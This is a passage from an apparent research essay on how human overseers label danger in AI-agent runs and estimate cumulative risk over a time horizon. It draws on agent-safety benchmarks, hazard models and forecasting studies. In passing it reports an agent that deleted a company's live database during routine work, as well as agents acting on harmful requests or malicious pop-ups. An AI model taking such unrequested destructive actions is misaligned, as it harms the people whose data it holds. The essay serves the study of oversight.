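The Phone-Harm benchmark in *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 harmful tasks for agents that operate a phone. To avoid hindsight, human annotators judged each proposed action from the user's goal and the current screen, without using anything that happened later. They labeled an action harmful if it would violate the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome. Adjudicators resolved disagreements using a written manual. Feng and colleagues also built an automated judge and report "high concordance" between it and the settled human labels, but they don't give a number.

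The tasks were chosen so that the harm in each one comes from an identifiable action, such as tapping "Send" or "Confirm". Annotators therefore don't have to work out how several innocent steps combine to cause harm, which probably makes agreement easier than it would be for the shared file.

The automated judge uses a different test for "harmful" depending on the source of the risk. For an agent's own mistakes, the test is the consequences of the action. For harmful user requests, it is whether the agent's reasoning shows an intention to comply, and for malicious pop-ups, it is whether the agent means to close or ignore the pop-up. An agent that intends harm but has only opened the home screen could get a different label depending on which test applies.

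Xiong and colleagues use three labels for unfinished runs. GPT-5.5 produced all 75,180 labels, of which 45% were "safe", 25% "unsafe" and 30% "potentially unsafe". They publish no agreement statistics. When describing the data, they reserve "potentially unsafe" for runs that carry a real risk but show no explicit harmful intent. However, they instruct their monitor to use it when harm is possible but not certain. A run in which an agent is almost sure to delete a database by mistake shows no harmful intent, so it could be "potentially unsafe" under the first definition and "unsafe" under the second.

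The middle label, "potentially unsafe", therefore mixes a judgement about intent with one about probability, and gives no number for either. A run with a 2% risk and one with a 60% risk could both get this label, although they fall on opposite sides of a 10% threshold. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the monitor let all such runs continue.

Applied to the agent that shares a file, the four schemes would plausibly give these labels:

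| Agent's action | Lin and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | No hazard | Continue | Safe | Safe |
| Moves it to a workspace folder | No hazard | Signal: ask the user | Potentially unsafe | Safe |
| Creates a public link | First hazard step | Boundary: stop | Unsafe | Harmful |

All four object to the public link. They differ over moving the file, which is when an overseer's warning would be most useful.

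### An obstacle in plain sight

Physical danger can be much easier to label. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to reach targets or run forward without hitting obstacles. A person labelled whether the agent had reached a forbidden area, and each label took about 0.1 seconds. At that speed, the three hours of labelling for their simplest tasks would produce about 108,000 labels.

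Labeling was this fast because only the obstacle itself counted as unsafe. According to the paper, annotators had "no need to deduce" whether the agent was about to crash. A learned model of the agent's movements predicted that instead.

Predicting failure can be difficult even when the obstacle is obvious. In one task, a puck has to avoid a black area. Xu and colleagues made two versions that differ only in how quickly the puck can change speed. One puck can stop from full speed in a single step, while the other needs 13. If both are heading straight for the black area at full speed and are five steps away, the first can still stop in time, but braking can no longer keep the second out.

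Now suppose the horizon is three steps. If danger means entering the black area, neither puck is in danger within that horizon, because neither can get there in time. If it means being unable to stop before the black area, the slow-braking puck is already in danger. Two overseers who know exactly how that puck moves could still give opposite answers if they define danger differently.

In software, an annotator can use a log to check whether a deletion command succeeded, which is almost as quick as checking for a collision. It takes longer to establish whether the user would have wanted the deletion.

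### Should disagreement be averaged away?

A majority vote can hide who is at risk. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answer, and 20 of them belong to a group that the answer is about. If 16 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80 call it harmful, the majority label is "safe" because only 32% of all raters object, even though 80% of the people with the most at stake do.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) was built to show such patterns. Its raters, who differ in age, gender, ethnic group and locale, gave more than 2.5 million safety ratings to 1,340 chatbot conversations, or nearly 1,900 per conversation. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes the dataset as treating differences of opinion as "diversity rather than bias".

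This is a strong objection to averaging annotators' judgments when they disagree about harm, because people can reasonably differ over whether an outcome is acceptable, and adding annotators won't resolve that. The objection is weaker for judgments of probability. If two people agree that a public link would be a leak, the chance that the agent creates one doesn't depend on whose values are better.

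A monitor still has to act on one definition of danger, because it can't both stop the agent and let it continue, but that definition doesn't have to be the majority's. A developer could count an outcome as danger if at least half of the raters in any affected group call it harmful, which would include the chatbot's answer above. The developer would then use the ratings to help define danger, and overseers would estimate how likely it is.

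Choosing such a rule is a policy decision that can't be derived from the data. *DICES Dataset* leaves open how disagreement should affect safety decisions and how many raters each conversation needs.

### What the definition has to settle

For the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, a usable definition might read:

> Danger occurs at the first tool call that makes live customer data unavailable, unless someone responsible for that data asked for the deletion. A rejected call does not count, but a successful deletion does, even if someone later restores the data. If the log does not show whether the call succeeded, the label is "unknown".

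The first sentence identifies an event that an annotator can look for and when it happens. It excludes the earlier point when the deletion became likely, because the probability estimate should cover that. A different definition could reasonably start at the point of no return, but everyone would have to use it. Now that Railway delays deletions, the definition may also need to specify whether a scheduled deletion is enough.

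A definition of danger has to specify whose permission counts, because a user can ask for something harmful. If an action is dangerous only when nobody told the agent to take it, annotators would have to excuse an agent that wiped a colleague's records at a user's request. Requiring permission from someone responsible for the data avoids this.

Annotators need a rule for failed attempts because existing schemes differ in how they treat them. Gu and colleagues' instructions count an attempted irreversible action as dangerous even if the system later reports that the action failed. This rule makes sense for catching agents that try to do damage, but it gives a higher probability of danger than counting only successful deletions.

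The "unknown" label keeps missing evidence from being counted as evidence of safety. Feng and colleagues tell their automated judge to answer no when it is unsure whether an agent's mistake is harmful, to avoid blocking too many actions. Using the same rule to record outcomes would make the measured risk too low.

The instructions also have to state what annotators may look at. Annotators who record outcomes should see the whole run, including anything discovered afterwards, but those who estimate probabilities should see only what was available at the point in the run where the question is asked. Preferably, the estimators shouldn't have labelled how the same run ended.

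Before asking overseers for probabilities, developers can have them apply the definition of danger to finished runs, including enough dangerous and borderline ones to reveal disagreements. If two overseers agree about those runs but give opposite answers about an unfinished one, they probably disagree about its risk, and developers can repeat the run many times to see whose answer is closer.

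## Whether answers change correctly with the time horizon

Two overseers can agree on what counts as danger, agree that an agent's next tool call carries a risk of one in a thousand, and still give opposite labels for the next 1,000 calls. If α is 10%, an overseer who calculates the cumulative risk gets 63% and answers yes, while one who applies the single-call figure to the whole period answers no. Psychologists have studied how people judge cumulative risk since the 1980s, mostly with questions about contraceptives and natural disasters.

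### Pregnancies and damaged houses

Shaklee and Fischhoff (1990) asked people how likely a woman is to avoid pregnancy over time with different contraceptives. If there is any risk of pregnancy, that chance falls as the years go by. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reports that only half of the participants realised this. The others thought the chance would stay the same, rise, or go up and down. Many of those who got the direction right underestimated how fast the chance falls. Participants also failed to notice how a small difference in short-term risk grows over time. For example, a side effect with a 1% yearly risk has a 10% chance of appearing within ten years, while one with a 3% yearly risk has a 26% chance.

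Doyle (1997) ran four studies, which covered both contraceptives and natural hazards. In one scenario, a house had a 0.005 probability of being hit in a year, which the text also expressed as 5 homes in 1,000. Participants estimated the probability for 1 month, 1 year, 5 years, 10 years, 25 years and 50 years. (For contraceptives, the longest periods were 15 and 25 years.) Some had to estimate the chance of avoiding the event throughout, and others the chance that it would happen at least once. These are the shares of participants whose answers did not move steadily in the right direction:

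| Question | Contraceptives | Natural hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the event throughout | 50% | 25% |
| The event happening at least once | 28% | 16% |

Overseers answer the "at least once" question, so the lower row is the relevant one. Its results are fairly encouraging, since at least 72% of people got the direction right. But Doyle told his participants the yearly risk and asked them about several periods, which makes it easier to notice that the answer should rise. An overseer also has to estimate the hazard, and may see only one horizon.

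Hardly anyone calculated the size of the change correctly. On the "at least once" questions, nobody used the right formula. The most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gave some participants answers above 100%, while others dropped the method when they reached that point. On the avoidance questions, two people used the right method. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, add that some of Doyle's participants gave the average risk for every period, or started from the yearly figure and adjusted it. Few people guessed.

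### How much harm multiplying does

In Doyle's example of the house, multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives 25% over 50 years, which is close to the correct answer of 22%. With a yearly risk of 10%, the same method gives 150% over 15 years, but the correct answer is 79%.

The error in kh depends on how large kh is. The true cumulative risk always lies between kh − (kh)²/2 and kh, so if kh is 10%, the true risk is between 9.5% and 10%. The table compares multiplying with ignoring the horizon, for a hazard of 0.1% per step.

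| Steps | Correct risk | Hazard × steps | Single-step risk repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 39% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 300% | 0.1% |

For rare dangers, ignoring the horizon is a much worse error than multiplying the single-step risk by the number of steps. At α = 10%, an overseer who multiplies starts answering yes at 100 steps instead of 106, which hardly matters, while one who gives the single-step risk for every horizon never answers yes. Multiplying does more harm at high thresholds. At α = 50%, an overseer who multiplies answers yes from 500 steps, although the correct answer is no until 693.

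The same holds when the risk differs between steps. Juslin and colleagues asked people about a production line with four steps, each with its own probability of causing an error. In their simulation of 10,000 such lines, with risks of up to 25% per step, adding the four risks gave almost exactly the right answer when the total risk was below 20%, but overestimated it above that. Averaging the risks gave too low an answer. In three experiments, people mostly relied on additive shortcuts like these and couldn't do the multiplication that the correct formula requires.

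Averaging the steps' hazards becomes less accurate as the number of steps grows, because the average of four hazards is a quarter of their sum, while the average of 100 is a hundredth. In the earlier example, 99 steps have a hazard of 0.0001 and one has a hazard of 0.1, so the correct probability of failure is 10.9%. Adding the hazards gives 11.0%, and averaging them gives 0.11%.

Overseers who add would therefore give usable labels at low thresholds, but not everyone adds. In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied how people judge the risk of at least one flood over a long period. They found that one group severely underestimated the risk and the other moderately overestimated it. We would expect this if the first group stayed close to the yearly figure and the second added, although the answers alone can't prove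 which method anyone used. The people who underestimated the risk also made more risk-seeking choices about insurance.

A split like this is bad for labels because averaging the answers doesn't correct the error. With a yearly flood risk of 1%, the risk over 30 years is 26%. Someone who adds up the yearly risks says 30%, and someone who repeats the yearly figure says 1%. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 15.5%, which gives the wrong label at α = 20%. Recruiting more annotators would only make the estimate of this wrong average more precise.

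### Forecasts of real events

Forecasters, like overseers, have to estimate the risk themselves instead of being given it. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked one randomly chosen group how likely the Assad regime in Syria was to fall in the next three months, and another how likely it was to fall in the next six. Ordinary forecasters put the chance at 40% over three months and 41% over six. Superforecasters, the top performers in a series of forecasting tournaments, put it at 15% and 24%.

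The original publication is most likely Mellers and colleagues' article on those tournaments, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. The details are somewhat uncertain. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes the comparison as between six and twelve months, and treats sensitivity to scope as part of forecaster training.

The ordinary forecasters' two figures imply that if the regime survived the first three months, it had only a 1.7% chance of falling in the next three. The superforecasters' figures imply a 10.6% chance, somewhat less than the 15% they gave for the first three months. If the hazard had been constant, the six-month answers should have been 64% and 28%. No forecaster answered both versions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the ordinary forecasters as a group seem to have ignored the period.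 The Syrian case is extreme; in Mellers's other comparisons, ordinary forecasters adjusted for the time frame, but too little.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) suggest that people often judge how strongly someone is inclined to do something and turn that into a probability. An inclination has no time limit, so the probability barely changes with the length of the period. An overseer who decides that an agent is careless could make the same mistake and give a 20% chance of failure whether the horizon is ten steps or 1,000.

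Their study used forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged whether various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the second group also judged whether borders would change. On average, the probabilities rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25 years. The instructions told forecasters that a cumulative risk can never go down, so the study tests only the size of the rise, not whether people get the direction right unaided.

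Tetlock and colleagues then checked which rule best predicted the later answers from the five-year ones. If a forecaster said 20% for five years, compounding gives 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, while adding gives 40% and 100%. Compounding was off by 8 percentage points on average, and adding by 10. This is weak evidence that people compound, because the scale only allowed multiples of 10% and 65% of all answers were zero. When the five-year answer is zero, both rules predict zero for every later period. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than compounding would predict.

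The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The table compares the average answers of the 11 nuclear proliferation experts and the 23 other forecasters with the probabilities that each group's ten-year figure would imply if the hazard were constant.

| Period | Experts | Constant hazard | Others | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
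| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts look far better, but part of the difference may come from the averaging. Suppose both members of a two-person group compound perfectly. One puts the ten-year risk at zero and the other at 26%, averaging 13%. Over 100 years, they say zero and 95%, averaging about 48%, which is much closer to the 42% in the table than to the 75% that 13% compounds to. A group that disagrees about the hazard will therefore seem to neglect the horizon even if every member compounds correctly.

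### When a flat answer is right

An overseer may not know which of two kinds of system is running. Suppose 10% of agents have a flaw that makes them delete live data at their first step, and the other 90% never delete any. The probability that a randomly chosen agent deletes live data is then 10%, whether it runs for one step, 100 or 1,000. An overseer who assumed an independent 10% risk at every step would estimate 65% over ten steps, when the correct figure is still 10%. If the agent completes its first step without deleting live data, the probability that it will do so later is zero.

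Usually a flaw takes longer to show. If 10% of agents are flawed and each of those has a 20% chance of deleting data at each step, the risk for a randomly picked agent is 2% at the first step and 8.9% over ten, and it never exceeds 10%. Compounding the 2% would give 18% over ten steps and 87% over 100. After ten clean steps, the probability that the agent has the flaw falls from 10% to 1.2%, and the risk at the next step falls from 2% to 0.24%. These probabilities fall because the clean steps make it more likely that this agent is sound, not because any agent has become safer.

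An answer that rises more slowly with the time horizon than compounding predicts may be correct. For example, a forecaster might think there is an even chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and that such a programme would have a 40% chance of succeeding in any five-year period. This forecaster should put the probability of success at 20% within five years, 32% within ten and 46% within 25. Compounding the 20% would give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25, so the forecaster would wrongly appear to have neglected the horizon.

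Tetlock and colleagues consider whether the real risk changed over time but reject this for 1997 to 2022. The outcomes seem too few to settle the question. On the nuclear questions, the event had happened in 1 of 42 cases after five years, in 4 after ten and in 5 after 25, and all of these cases concerned India, Pakistan or North Korea. The 40% and 41% estimates for Syria are harder to defend, since they make sense only if almost all the risk fell in the first three months.

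A hazard can stay above zero forever without making danger certain. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give the example of a hazard that starts at 1/2 and halves at each step. The cumulative risk is 50% after one step, 62.5% after two and 67% after three, and it levels off at about 71%. If the hazard shrinks more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n+1), which falls towards zero. Danger becomes certain in the second case because its hazards, unlike those in the first, add up to infinity. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that danger eventually occurs with probability 1 if the hazards never fall below a series of lower bounds that adds up to infinity.

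How much an overseer's estimate should rise with the number of steps k therefore depends on whether the danger comes from a new chance of failure at each step or from a fixed trait of the system, and the overseer may have no way to know which.

### Which pattern AI agents follow

In a 2025 analysis, Ord found that a constant hazard per minute of human working time fitted METR's data. A plausible mechanism he gave is that a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and an agent that has come through the first hour is as likely to fail in the second as it was in the first. On the same kind of task, people did better than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about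 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord noted that a mixture of people with different abilities would also produce such a curve.

His later reversal rests on a more flexible survival curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, and s sets the scale. A κ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a κ below 1 means a falling one. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. As Zhao showed, differences between tasks can produce the same result, so these values don't establish that the hazard falls within any one task.

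The uncertainty is greatest for rare failures. If an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks and its hazard is constant, it should reach 99% success on tasks that take a person 52 seconds. With κ at 0.6, the tasks would have to be about 3 seconds long. Ord concludes that the task lengths for 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain", and an overseer working with α = 1% has to judge risks in this range.

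*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite, that the hazard rises during a run, but its data don't quite show this. Agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third. The hazard concerns the first failure, and these averages include steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong. The same study found that agents rarely recover from an error. If steps after the first error tend to be wrong, accuracy will fall during the run even if the hazard of a first error is constant.

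*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would predict 33%. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. On its own, however, persistence would raise the share of error-free runs, because errors that cluster in a few runs leave more of the others clean. The long tasks may instead have been harder from the start. This is consistent with the share of runs in which DeepSeek V3 failed early, which rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones. Across all ten models, average success fell from 76% to 51% on the longer tasks, while a constant hazard applied to the average would predict 34%. The drop is smaller than predicted because averaging over different models again flattens the curve.

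A better argument for a rising hazard is that errors can stay hidden for a while. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which errors tended to begin early and show symptoms late. It also sets out a simple model in which, at each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing and some chance of recovering. If runs with errors never recover, the risk of failure is 5.5% over ten steps and 89% over 100. If they have a 50% chance of recovering at each step, the risk is 2.1% over ten steps and 23% over 100.

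Overseers can therefore infer little about a long run from its early steps. In each row of the next table, the risk over ten steps is 5.5%.

| Source of the risk | Risk over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A flaw in some agents that shows at the first step | 5.5% |
| A falling hazard, with κ = 0.6 | 20% |
| A constant hazard | 43% |
| Hidden errors that the agent never corrects | 89% |

At α = 10%, the correct answer is no for the first row and yes for the others. At α = 50%, it is yes only for the last row. The evidence so far doesn't show which pattern AI agents follow, and nearly all of it concerns failed tasks, which may not follow the same curve as dangerous actions. A constant hazard is a reasonable middle assumption when nothing else is known. Marking overseers down for departing from it would be a mistake when they have a specific reason, such as having seen the agent overlook an error.

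### What to count as a step

Whether a hazard rises or falls also depends on the unit used for task length. Ord measured the length of a task by how long it takes a person, but a minute of human work doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, but rises again beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent's hazard appears to fall over the first half hour of human time, the reason may just be that difficulty hardly increases over most of that range.

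The natural unit for measuring danger is a chance to do damage. Shen and colleagues count *safety-critical opportunities*, the points where the agent could break a safety rule. A hundred messages about Japanese literature, for example, give an agent no chance to delete a file. If the hazard at every opportunity is at least h, the cumulative risk is at least what the constant-hazard formula gives for h, where k is the number of opportunities, not messages. This bound is a mathematical result, not a measurement, and it holds even if the agent's successive actions depend on one another.

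Their experiments show that the messages in between can still matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to delete a file but to make a backup first. After dozens of harmless messages on other subjects, the user asks the agent to resume the deletion. GPT-5.5 completed tasks unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the final request repeated the backup rule, and in 12.4% when it didn't. With a short history, the rate was 1.0% whether or not the request repeated the rule. When the rule was left out, the long history therefore made unsafe completion about 12 times as likely, even though the extra messages added no opportunities to fail.

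A session can therefore become risky in two ways. One deletion after a long conversation carries a risk of 12.4%, and 15 deletions in a short session carry a risk of 14% if each has a hazard of 1%. An overseer who counted only messages would miss the second danger, and one who counted only deletions would miss the first. (The scenarios each contain a single sensitive action, so the experiments don't test how risk builds up over several.)

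Opportunities to fail would be an awkward unit for the horizon because nobody knows in advance when they will come. A run might contain ten within a minute or none all day. Tool calls are a better unit because they can be counted automatically from a log, but overseers then have to estimate how many opportunities the next 100 calls will bring.

To estimate the chance that a run fails, an overseer needs to know how risky actions are spread across runs as well as their average number. Suppose agents make an average of one deletion per 100-call run, and each deletion has a 10% chance of destroying live data. If every run contains exactly one deletion, the risk per run is 10%. If one run in ten contains ten deletions and the rest contain none, the average risk is 6.5%, because the deletions are concentrated in fewer runs. Agents can also take risky actions that the task doesn't require. At PocketOS,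 the agent made a deletion during routine work that required none, so an overseer who counted only planned deletions would have expected zero.

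## When people's probabilities match what happens

An overseer who correctly accounts for the horizon can still give wrong labels if their probabilities near α don't match how often danger follows. People in several occupations forecast what will happen within a fixed period, and their records range from almost perfect calibration to predictions only modestly better than chance.

### Rain in St. Louis

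The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, meteorology has the largest sets of forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for precipitation and temperature.

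An experiment in St. Louis shows how much the match between probabilities and outcomes depends on the exact question. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters during one winter. Each set covered a twelve-hour period that ended at most 36 hours ahead. The forecasters first gave the average probability of measurable rain or snow at a single point in the area, the forecast they routinely issued to the public. These probabilities averaged 22.9%, and the observed frequency was 22.7%. Low probabilities tended to be slightly too high and high ones slightly too low, so if anything the forecasters were too cautious.

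They also estimated the probability of rain or snow somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 gauges. Their estimates averaged 24.0%, but the true figure was 33.2%. In 59 of the 771 sets, they gave precipitation somewhere in the area a lower probability than precipitation at one particular gauge, although it can't be less likely.

The same people made both forecasts at the same time, so a general lack of skill can't explain the difference, but a difference in feedback might. The Weather Service normally measured precipitation at one official gauge, so forecasters could check their forecasts for a point but not for the whole area. Winkler and Murphy suggest that feedback and experience might correct the area forecasts, though they didn't test this. Overseers could make the same mistake, because asking whether an AI system will fail at least once in 100 steps has the same form as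 asking whether precipitation will fall somewhere in an area.

Forecasters today also start with the output of weather models, whereas an overseer reading a log often has no initial estimate to work from. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found that human forecasters improve on the models' raw output, so part of their skill lies in correcting a number they already have.

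### Pneumonia and violence

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981), Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The physicians weighed symptoms sensibly and appeared to use the base rate correctly, but they overestimated the probability of pneumonia. An overseer who overestimates risk in the same way could rank runs well and still answer yes to many whose risk is below α.

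Feedback in this kind of work is uneven. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more likely, so in ordinary practice they would learn less about the patients they had thought were healthy.

Predicting violence is harder still. *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed 357 patients whom clinicians in a psychiatric emergency department thought likely to be violent, along with comparison patients of the same age, race, sex and admission status. Over six months, it found violence in 53% of the first group and 36% of the second. Predictions about women were no better than chance.

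These figures measure discrimination, not calibration, because the clinicians gave no probabilities. They imply that about 60% of the patients who became violent had been in the group predicted to be violent, compared with 50% by chance. The matching makes the test strict, because clinicians got no credit for knowing, for example, that one age group is more violent than another.

The clinicians probably learned little from experience, because a clinician who heard only about the recorded violent incidents would have missed many others. Lidz and colleagues had to interview patients at home, question people who knew them well and search official records to find the incidents. This uncovered more violence than other methods had.

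Physicians did somewhat better over a shorter period, in a place where staff could watch the patients. *Correlates of accuracy in the assessment of psychiatric inpatients' risk of violence* reports physicians' estimates of the probability that each of 226 inpatients would attack someone in their first week in hospital. The physicians correctly identified 67% of the patients who did and 69% of those who didn't. The settings differ too much to attribute the improvement to the shorter period alone. Even at this accuracy, if 10% of patients attacked someone, about four in five of the patients flagged would be false alarms.

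A formula can do better than clinicians at this task. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, in *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses*, compared clinicians' ratings of concern with a statistical procedure over six months. The procedure missed fewer violent patients and raised fewer false alarms. (The researchers estimated its accuracy retrospectively, with a correction for having fitted it to the same data.)

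### Overconfidence or noise?

In calibration research, *overconfidence* usually means giving probabilities that are too extreme. A forecaster is overconfident at both ends if events given a probability of 90% happen 70% of the time and events given a probability of 10% happen 30% of the time. The pneumonia physicians instead erred in one direction.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, cite many studies in which people were mostly overconfident. But Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's answers can produce the same pattern without any bias.

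Suppose an overseer judges 200 runs, 100 with a true failure risk of 20% and 100 with a true risk of 40%. The overseer's estimate is exactly right half the time, 20 percentage points too high a quarter of the time, and 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

| Stated risk | Number of runs | Share that end in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 20% |
| 20% | 75 | 27% |
| 40% | 75 | 33% |
| 60% | 25 | 40% |

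The overseer's answers are correct on average, at 20% for runs with a 20% risk and 40% for runs with a 40% risk, even though they look severely overconfident. The extreme answers are wrong because only an error can produce them. An answer of 60%, for example, always comes from a 40% run that the overseer overestimated.

Noise can also make people look too cautious. Someone judging a 1% risk can be at most one point too low but may be 20 points too high, so the average estimate for nearly safe cases will tend to be too high. Researchers may then find overconfidence if they group cases by the stated probability, but underconfidence if they group the same cases by the true probability.

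The objection is sound, but the labels are still miscalibrated. The runs that this overseer puts at 60% have a 40% risk of failure, whatever the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because averaging several independent answers reduces random error but not a shared bias.

### Training, practice and teams

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, tested several ways to improve forecasts in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which forecasters answered 199 questions about world events. The project randomly assigned people to receive probability training or none, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and covered base rates, averaging estimates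 and common errors such as overconfidence. All forecasters could see their own Brier scores.

The next table gives average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project's scale runs from 0 to 2, and the table halves the published scores to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
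|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the score of people working alone by 0.015, and teamwork improved the score of untrained people by 0.035. Those are useful gains for the effort, but waiting helped more. Untrained people working alone scored better in the last week than trained teams had in the middle two, because much of the uncertainty had gone by then. Asking overseers to forecast over fewer steps could help in the same way.

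Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so their raw scores aren't perfectly comparable. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this and still found clear benefits from training and teamwork. Calibration was good overall, but all groups were somewhat overconfident, especially untrained forecasters. The worst errors came from people who gave a probability of 100% and didn't update it. When they gave it in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

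The effects of practice are harder to isolate. Superforecasters averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, while members of ordinary teams averaged 1.6. In the project's later years, previous participation alone made no significant difference, but people who forecast more often on each question tended to do better. Repeated attention may improve forecasts, or more capable people may revise theirs more often.

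The team results compare the scores of individual members, who could share news and arguments, with the scores of people who could not. They don't show that a team's combined forecast beats the average of the same number of people working separately.

### Starting from a base rate

The project trained forecasters to start from the base rate of a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases, and then adjust for whatever was different about the current case. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could record which of ten principles they had used, and comparison with past cases had the clearest link to accuracy. This correlation may not be causal, because people may use the method more on questions where good comparisons exist.

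An overseer might apply the method to an agent that has run into a credential error. Suppose agents ran into the same error in 400 earlier sessions, and 12 of those ended in danger within 100 tool calls. The base rate is 3%, so an overseer who knows nothing else should answer no at α = 10%. But in 40 of the sessions the agent also had a token that allowed deletions, and 8 of those 40 ended in danger. An overseer who sees that the agent has such a token should start from 20% instead and answer yes.

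The narrower class matches the case better but gives a less precise estimate. The 95% interval for 8 out of 40 is about 9% to 36%, so even the "yes" answer is slightly uncertain. Narrowing the class again to sessions where the agent had also ignored an instruction might leave only two or three.

Forecasters who start from a good base rate can also be surprised. One tournament question, opened on 1 September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. If the daily risk was constant, the chance of such a death in the rest of the year was about 4% by then.

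On the halved scale, trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. This result is only weak evidence against the advice, because a calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 20% chance should expect one in five of them to happen, and will score badly on those.

### Combining three mediocre answers

Suppose three overseers put the risk that a run ends in danger at 10%, 40% and 70%, and it does end in danger. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.42. The average of their answers is 40%, which has a squared error of 0.36. If the run had ended safely, the two figures would have been 0.22 and 0.16. The difference is 0.06 either way because it equals the variance of the three answers. The averaged answer's squared error is therefore never higher than the members' average squared error, though it can be much higher than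 the best member's.

Averaging overseers' estimates can also give a result too close to the base rate. Suppose 20% of all runs end in danger, and each of three overseers knows a different fact that alone raises the risk to 40%. One has seen the credential error, another the powerful token, and the third the ignored instruction. Their average is 40%, but the three facts together should put the risk higher.

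In odds, a 20% risk is 0.25 (one dangerous run to four safe ones) and a 40% risk is 0.667, so each fact multiplies the odds by 2.67. If the facts are independent among dangerous runs and also among safe ones, the combined odds are

0.25 × 2.67³ ≈ 4.7

which is a risk of 83%. Three overseers who each say 40% can therefore jointly have strong evidence of danger.

*Recalibration* adjusts stated probabilities with a formula, without asking anyone to think again. One formula that Han and Budescu describe is

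p̂ = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1−p)^γ)

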